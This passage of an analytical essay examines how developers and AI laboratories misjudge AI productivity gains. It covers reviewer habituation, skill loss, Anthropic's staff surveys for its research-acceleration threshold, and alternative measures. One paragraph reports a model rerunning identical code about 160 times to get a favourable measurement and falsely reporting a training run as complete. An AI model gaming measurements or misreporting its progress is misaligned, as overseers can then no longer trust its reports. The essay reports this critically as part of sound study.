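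The developer still has to decide how much to check. Suppose that checking takes *c* minutes and has a probability *q* of catching a mistake that would otherwise cost *L* minutes later. Checking saves time on average if

q × L > c

If *q* is 10% and the mistake would waste two hours, a check is worth doing if it takes up to 12 minutes. A developer who thinks *q* is only 5% would spend at most 6 minutes checking, and so would skip a useful 10-minute check.

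Misjudging an agent's reliability is a separate mistake from misjudging how much time it saves, and a developer can make either one without the other. I know of no study that tests whether people who overestimate the time AI saves them also check its work less.

### Do people check less as they gain experience?

There is better evidence that people automatically approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience. The Decoder reports usage data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

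Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

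*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by following the same 400 reviewers over seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often.

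The researchers also report a larger rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last. But they seem to have sorted reviews by how many the reviewer had already done. If so, the last tenth contains only reviews by the people who did the most, and they may have been more lenient all along. The comparison of each reviewer's earlier and later reviews is more reliable.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. *Habituation at the Gate* treats this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less carefully. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because better code would produce the same pattern. Reviewers who find fewer problems approve more often and comment less. The agents received updates during the period that may have improved their code, and the researchers had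 no direct measure of code quality.

Two findings count against that explanation. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, and the typical pull request didn't get smaller. Reviewers also approved fewer pull requests written by people, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. Still, they could have learned which agents' work deserved approval. Habit probably explains some of the change, but the data can't show how much.

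Developers can also check an agent's code carefully but neglect its other actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code still often approved some kind of agent action without close review, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file. The share among other developers was 67%, which isn't a significant difference. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Code review can miss the harm these actions cause, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

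### How the error could sustain itself

Developers who misjudge their speedup could make choices that keep them from correcting the mistake. A developer who overrates AI delegates more work to it, which leaves fewer tasks done by hand to compare with AI-assisted ones. They may also become slower without AI. If so, AI will save them more time relative to working by hand, and their original belief will partly come true.

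The best evidence that using AI leads to more use comes from the third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI, do two without it, or answer a personality questionnaire. Everyone then chose whether to use AI on two more easy tasks. Those who started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started without it. They also agreed less that doing the tasks independently was faster.

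This shows that using AI can increase later use, but not that a belief about speed caused the increase. Yu and colleagues asked about speed only after people had made their choices, so some may have been justifying those choices. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have carried on with the method they started with. The whole sequence took one session, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months.

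Delegating more leads almost automatically to the next step, losing the comparison between working with AI and working by hand. In the original five-task example, the biased developer works by hand only on the task where AI is least useful, so never sees that the third and fourth tasks would have taken an hour each. Some developers in METR's second trial refused to do tasks without AI when METR paid them to. But the comparison was never very informative, since a developer would need about 200 tasks in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a 19% slowdown. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people who had just done two tasks by hand used AI about as often afterwards as those who had only answered the questionnaire.

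It is much less certain that experienced developers become slower without AI. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that unaided skills atrophy, but their trial was too short to test it. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same developers' unaided speed before and after a long period of heavy AI use, and I know of no study that has done so.

In the closest experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn new skills. Fifty-two developers wrote two short programs using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could produce complete, correct code for both programs. The AI group took about 23 minutes to write the programs and the others about 25, which is not a significant difference. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin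 works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about debugging.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three that involved more thinking, such as asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But the developers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. Each pattern also had only about four people on average. And because the experiment tested whether people learned a new library in half an hour, it provides little evidence about whether someone with ten years of practice forgets how to program.

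*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) describes randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks outside programming, including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's performance while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people had come to expect immediate answers. A developer affected this way could be slower without AI, even if they had forgotten nothing, because they might give up on a bug sooner. It isn't clear how long such an effect would last.

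Developers' own accounts can't show whether their skills have declined. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), software engineers described finishing tasks more slowly when language models were unavailable. They would say the same if the models saved them time and their skills hadn't changed. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners identified skill degradation as a challenge, but the study notes that these answers don't establish a measurable change in ability.

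People may also find it hard to notice such a change in themselves. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), nearly all the junior developers said that AI creates dependence in general, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. Some of those denials may be accurate. One developer who didn't deny it said that having to give up Claude and use only GPT "alone would wreck me".

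If developers do become slower without AI, their belief that AI speeds them up could come true even if their work with AI gets no faster. Going by METR's first trial, an hour's work by hand takes 71 minutes with AI. If the developer's unaided time also rose to 71 minutes, AI would no longer slow them down. If it rose to 89, AI would save 20% of the time, as developers believed it had after the trial. A new trial would then show a real speedup, although the work would still take 71 minutes with AI, 11 more than it once took by hand.

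Weaker skills could also slow down work with AI, since developers need to read and debug the code it produces. The time ratio would then fall less, or not at all. Better tools are a much simpler explanation than lost skills for the improvement among developers who returned for METR's second trial, since it began within months of the first, though lost skills could in principle explain part of the improvement.

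### Would people delegate less if they knew the truth?

If overrating AI causes overuse, correcting the belief should reduce use. I know of no study that told developers their true speedup and then observed how much they delegated. Yu and colleagues recommend trying to change people's beliefs about how much time AI saves, but didn't test this. Experiments on other beliefs about AI have given mixed results.

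*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI recommendations that classified images as "over 21" or "under 21". Some participants also received information about the AI's accuracy. This information made their beliefs about its accuracy somewhat better calibrated, but didn't meaningfully change how they used its advice. The experiment is a poor test of whether people's belief about the AI's overall accuracy affects how they use its advice, because the information barely changed that belief, which averaged 68.2% with the information and 67.0% without it.

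*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which information about automation changed employers' beliefs. Their plans to adopt AI rose by 13% relative to the average, but their hiring didn't detectably change. This suggests that beliefs about AI can affect what people intend to do with it. But the employers weren't misjudging a tool they had used, and developers who use AI every day may be harder to persuade than employers who are still making plans.

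Knowing about a problem isn't always enough to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the problems probably didn't make anyone careless. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear about them and to tire of approving actions.

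Researchers could test how a misjudged speedup affects delegation without measuring speed again. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of developers how much AI had changed task times in a trial of similar work, then record which tasks developers in both halves later used AI for. In the original five-task example, correct beliefs would cut the number of delegated tasks from four to two. Researchers could detect a fall that large with about 20 tasks in each group if the tasks were independent, but they would need more because each developer's tasks resemble one another.

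### Reasons to keep using AI

After METR's first trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Only 44% had used it before the trial, so the habit was new for at least some of those who continued. Becker and colleagues take the continued use as a sign that developers were getting significant value from Cursor, and doubt that misjudged speed alone explains the decision.

Continued use can't show how much of that value was real, because someone who wrongly believes that a tool saves 20% of their time has a reason to keep it. But developers also have good reasons to use AI besides speed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 72% said that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks, and the same share said that agents made coding more enjoyable. Supervising agents can be tiring too. Half of respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five kinds of supervision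 were very or extremely demanding. Developers can reasonably decide that supervising agents is still better than doing the work by hand.

AI also lets people do things they couldn't easily have done before. One developer in METR's first trial said that Cursor had shown him how to write a test for a project's user interface, which he hadn't known how to do. A participant in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technologies. Without AI, work like this might take days of study or not get done at all, so even a badly biased estimate of the speedup would probably lead to the right choice. But the participant who used unfamiliar technologies could check only that the project worked, not the code underneath, so delegating made it harder to judge the quality of the work.

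As tools improve, developers will be right to delegate more tasks, even if saving time is their only goal. A developer who gives agents much more work in late 2026 than in early 2025 may simply have noticed that the agents got better.

A preference for easier work can also make the effects of misjudging speed worse. Suppose the developer in the original five-task example is willing to spend up to 20% more time on a task if AI makes it easier. With accurate beliefs, they would delegate the first three tasks and finish all five in 4.7 hours. That is six minutes slower than the fastest choice, but they accept the extra time in exchange for easier work. With a belief factor of 0.67, they would delegate all five tasks. They would delegate the fifth because they expect it to take 64 minutes and would accept 72, but it would actually take 96, which is 36 minutes longer than without AI. The five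 tasks would take 5.6 hours in total, 12% longer than without AI.

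## What happens when companies and AI laboratories rely on self-reports?

A developer who overestimates how much time AI saves them wastes some of their own hours. When a company surveys all its developers and bases its plans on their average estimate, the same error affects everyone's work. The average also looks more reliable than it is because it combines many people's estimates.

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If *B* is a bias that everyone shares and *s* is the typical size of the individual errors, the average of *n* estimates will be roughly

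true effect + B ± s ÷ √n

Averaging the answers of 100 respondents shrinks the effect of individual errors to a tenth of its size but leaves the shared bias, *B*, unchanged. The average estimate in METR's first trial was 39 percentage points too optimistic. A company that surveyed a thousand such developers would get a very precise average that was still too optimistic.

### From an estimate to a staffing decision

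Suppose ten developers do work that would take 400 hours a week without AI, and they report that AI saves 20% of that time. Their manager concludes that eight people can do the work and moves the other two elsewhere. If AI actually makes the work take 19% longer, it takes 476 hours, but the eight developers have only 320, enough for about two thirds of it. Missed deadlines may not reveal the mistake, because software projects often run late for other reasons. A manager who believes the estimate may even respond to the delays by giving more of the work to AI.

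Each of these steps is plausible, but the documented cases cover only some of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites press reports about two companies. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive told staff to prove that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people. In August 2025, the press reported that Coinbase had dismissed engineers who would not use AI tools. The paper itself studies a third, a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year.

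So companies hire, dismiss and set targets according to what they believe AI can do, but none of these accounts links that belief to employees' reports of time saved. The researchers say that such mandates rely on the large gains industry leaders publicly promise. Some managers have probably also cut budgets or staff because of an internal survey, but this is an inference.

Pressure from employers to use AI would probably make self-reports less accurate, because a developer whose employer dismisses people for avoiding AI has a reason to report a large time saving. Still, staff surveys don't always show large savings. Most developers at BNY Mellon reported savings too small to justify reassigning anyone.

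### What Anthropic asked its staff

AI laboratories also use staff estimates to judge whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. Faster research could lead to more capable models, which would speed up research further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration.

Anthropic describes the threshold in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group in 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by fitting roughly two years of progress into one.

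Anthropic used to rule this out with automated research tasks, but its recent models exceed the best human performance on them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR notes elsewhere that the survey for the previous model, Opus 4.5, also had fewer than 20 respondents.

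The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

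Even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been weak evidence, because it was the lowest answer available and covered both a 1% chance and a 45% chance. METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge people towards low answers, since one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Citing its own trial, it also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

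METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the months in which the public had used the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but made no redactions.)

The employees also estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x.

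For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't ask anyone to clarify their answer, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. If a typical answer was within a factor of two of the average, sampling error would be only about 0.5x either way, but a bias shared by the respondents could be far larger.

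The two productivity figures don't show how much more useful Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6, because an arithmetic mean of multiples is higher than a geometric mean of the same answers, and the groups may have differed. Tracking change is also difficult when it relies on memory. Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* asked employees what share of their work had involved AI 12 months before, in bands 20 percentage points wide. People can remember how often they used a tool more easily than they can judge how much time it saved, but both are hard to recall after a year.

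### Does 4x more productive staff mean 2x faster progress?

Even if Anthropic's staff really are four times as productive, the company estimates that this speeds up AI progress by less than 2x, because research also needs computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity uplift of roughly 40x.

The research organisation Redwood Research disputes the second estimate. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. If computing power for experiments stays the same, then

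pace of progress = ⅔·Lᵃ + ⅓

*L* is the productivity uplift and *a* is how strongly research output depends on labour. The author's best guess for *a* is 0.55, but anything from 0.3 to 0.7 is plausible. The table applies this formula to several uplifts, including 2.7x. That would be the actual uplift behind a reported 4x if Anthropic's staff had the same belief factor, 0.67, as the developers in METR's first trial.

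| Productivity uplift | Pace if a = 0.3 | Pace if a = 0.55 | Pace if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (the author's own guess) | 1.09x | 1.18x | 1.24x |
| 2.7x (the staff's 4x, corrected) | 1.23x | 1.48x | 1.67x |
| 4x (as reported) | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |
| Uplift needed to double the pace | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x |

If research depends strongly on labour, a misjudgment as large as the one in 2025 determines whether the model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's figure of 40x would require *a* to be about 0.25, slightly below the range the author considers plausible. The author asks Anthropic to publish its model or let a third party review it.

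The formula also requires a specific measure of uplift, *L*, which is how many times faster all the employees would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. Anthropic hasn't published the wording of its question, and its staff may have answered a different one, such as how much longer their current tasks would take by hand. Answers to that question would include low-value tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick. METR guesses that people read Anthropic's surveys this way, and that this inflates their answers.

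Anthropic's second measure doesn't depend on opinions about productivity. It combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one index and compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. With Mythos Preview, the rate rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic concludes that AI didn't cause the increase, mainly because the people responsible for the advances said in interviews that AI hadn't helped them significantly.

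The benchmark index can show that progress sped up, but Anthropic relied largely on its researchers' self-reports to decide why. Those reports may well be right, since it's probably easier to remember whether AI contributed a key idea than to estimate how much time it saved. But outsiders can't check either kind of report, because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret.

### Errors in both directions

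A laboratory that overrates AI may hand over research to it too early. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

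The system card also describes work that a less attentive supervisor might have accepted. After optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a favourable measurement. In another session, it mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run was complete.

Overestimating speedups can also cause false alarms. The Redwood Research article says its author would shorten their median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years if they came to believe the 4x figure. A laboratory or government that shortened its forecast as much because of a mistaken poll could rush into costly precautions, and people might take the next warning less seriously.

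Underrating AI is harder to notice than overrating it, because there seems to be no reason to investigate. Anthropic's checks were more likely to find overrating. For Opus 4.6, the company questioned the five employees whose answers implied higher capability, and for Mythos Preview, it investigated claims that the model had made large contributions. Neither check would have identified anyone who had underrated the model. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias in the Mythos Preview check.

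A question about replacing researchers can also miss partial automation of their work. METR points out that if AI ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction, progress could speed up massively without any researcher being replaced.

Laboratories can't avoid both errors by applying a standard discount. Suppose staff correctly report an uplift of 5.3x, which would double the pace of progress in the middle column of the table. A company that discounts their answer by the 2025 belief factor would get about 3.6x and conclude that progress was only 1.67x as fast. The discount helps only if people are still as biased as METR's developers were, and nobody has measured that.

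### What could replace self-reports?

Several methods avoid asking people how much AI helps them. Each has its own way of giving a wrong answer:

| Method | What it measures | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counting output | Commits, pull requests or releases | More units needn't mean more value |
| Model-estimated human time | How long finished work would take by hand | Nobody would have done all of it by hand |
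| Agent transcripts | What people and agents did in each session | They miss work done away from the tool |
| Fixed-task trials | Time or quality on the same task | The task may not resemble ordinary work |
| Randomizing whole developers | Difference between people with and without AI | It needs many people, and some will refuse to join |

### Counting pull requests and releases

The company with the doubling goal chose merged pull requests per engineer as its measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month before the mandate and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

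A simple before-and-after comparison of even this objective count overstates AI's effect, because other things changed at the company too. The researchers therefore compared each developer with colleagues in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate was that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more. More cautious statistical methods gave smaller average effects.

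A target gives people a reason to game it, for example by splitting one change into three. The researchers looked for this and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. But the researchers say their checks don't show what the extra code was worth.

The company counted only how much its engineers produced, so the count also did not include a large shift in code review from people to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

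The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The extra pull requests also cost money. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

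Counts closer to the finished product give much smaller gains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the study that MIT Sloan reported on. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools they used, developers produced:

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
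|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Excluding agents that work on their own, coding activity rose by 140% and releases by 30%. The usual summary slightly exaggerates this contrast by giving 180% for coding activity, a figure that includes those agents. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers didn't estimate the agents' effect on releases because such agents can't release software directly.

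Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing and testing. They model output as a combination of AI-assisted work *X* and human effort *H*, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both count equally, this means

output = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 26%. After that, output hardly grows however much code AI produces, because human effort limits it. The equal weights are only an example, but output would level off with other weights too.

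A manager who counted commits would therefore see almost a threefold gain, and one who counted releases would see a gain of less than a third. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen, but people's total use of new apps in the apps' first three months had not. The extra apps might be poor, or people might not have found them yet.

Industry-wide totals are even harder to interpret. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that public coding activity has risen, but cautions that this doesn't establish how much more usable software people produced. Counts of developers and projects on GitHub, for example, include inactive ones.

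A count can also fail to show a real improvement. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the interruption as a natural experiment, following 297 Fable 5 users and 8,908 Opus 4.8 users. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

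The title claims more than this result supports. Over 90% of these users' pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Merging mostly showed that the author was satisfied, so the merge rate is a poor measure of code quality or of how long the work took. METR's pilot, by contrast, found a 1.8x speedup for Fable 5 over the older Opus 4.6 on one fixed task. The two results are compatible if people use a better model to do each job faster or more thoroughly but don't start more jobs.

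### Asking a model how long the work would take by hand

Counting output gives a one-line fix the same weight as a week's work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead estimated how long each change would take a person, using pull requests from the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gave three language models each pull request's description, commit messages and a sample of the code, and asked how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce exactly that change without AI. It then took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each contributor's working day.

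Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure comes from only two days out of 101, and the share fell to 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025. The rise from 1% at the end of 2025 to 8% is better established because it is based on many more days.

The models' estimates were closely aligned on which changes were larger, with correlations of at least 0.95, but not on how large they were. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR's developers were similarly better at ranking tasks than at judging the overall effect of AI.

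The main problem, which better estimates wouldn't remove, is that engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently. Epoch AI therefore treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved. The study also doesn't measure how long the contributors worked, so it can't give a speedup for any of them.

Agent transcripts contain more information than finished code changes, because they record the instructions, the failed attempts and the times at which people typed. METR used them to calculate speedups for its own staff. Epoch AI warns that METR's check of the model's estimates against people's doesn't apply to Epoch's own study, where the models saw only the finished changes. But transcripts don't record time spent reading the code elsewhere or explaining it to a colleague, so speedups calculated from transcripts alone will tend to leave out the human work that delays releases.

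### Trials that more people might accept

A randomized trial measures how long work takes without AI instead of estimating it, but METR's second trial lost developers and tasks because people didn't want to work without AI. In its February update, METR lists several designs that might help, including a shorter, more intensive trial, perhaps with higher pay. People who would refuse to give up AI on half their tasks for several months may be willing to give it up for three days. But a short trial can't show the effect of gaining experience, which mattered a great deal at the company with the doubling goal.

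Researchers can also give everyone the same task, which prevents participants from holding back the jobs where AI would help most and makes finished work easier to compare. But their choice of task can determine the result. A small new program would probably favour AI, as in the Copilot experiment of 2022, while a subtle change to an old project might not.

Researchers could also randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. Participants would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks. METR expects that more people would refuse to take part, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely. It also expects that the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

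A rough calculation shows how much less. When developers differ from one another, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(τ² + σ²/m) ÷ b²

Here *m* is the number of tasks per developer, σ is the variation between tasks (0.62 in METR's first trial), and τ is the variation between developers. If τ is 0.3 and each developer does 15 tasks, detecting a 19% slowdown takes about 60 developers in each group, or 1,800 tasks in all. Randomizing each task separately would take about 400 tasks. The value of τ is a guess, but adding tasks per developer can't make up for having too few developers, because it reduces only the second term in the brackets.

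Randomizing whole teams would let a company measure review time and finished projects as well as coding, an advantage the calculation leaves out. A team is often the more sensible unit to randomize, because two developers on the same team can't be compared cleanly if one has to review the other's AI-generated code.

### Asking better questions

Surveys will remain part of the evidence because trials are slow and expensive, and outsiders can't run them on a model that a laboratory hasn't released. METR mainly advises asking about the value of people's work instead of their speed. In one question, it asks how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, which should keep quick but unimportant tasks from inflating the answer.

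METR recommends that questions about replacing researchers let people give any percentage, or at least include an option for a chance below 1%. It also recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people, and describing how long they had used the model. These changes take little effort and would fix clear faults in the Opus 4.6 survey, but they wouldn't remove a bias that the respondents share.

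METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about their company's employees, because they might give more grounded and less biased answers. They see more of what a team delivers but, like the developers, can't observe what the team would have delivered without AI. In METR's first trial, the outside experts predicted larger time savings than the developers did. Managers who have paid for AI tools or promised results from them may also want the tools to have worked. The Redwood Research article favors asking employees who have thought carefully about what "uplift" means, even if they aren't a representative sample, and ideally having a third party question them. No study has compared the accuracy of these groups.

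METR would like to survey the same people again to compare what they expected with what they later report. If the two match, the respondents were consistent, but someone would still have to measure their work to find out whether they were right.
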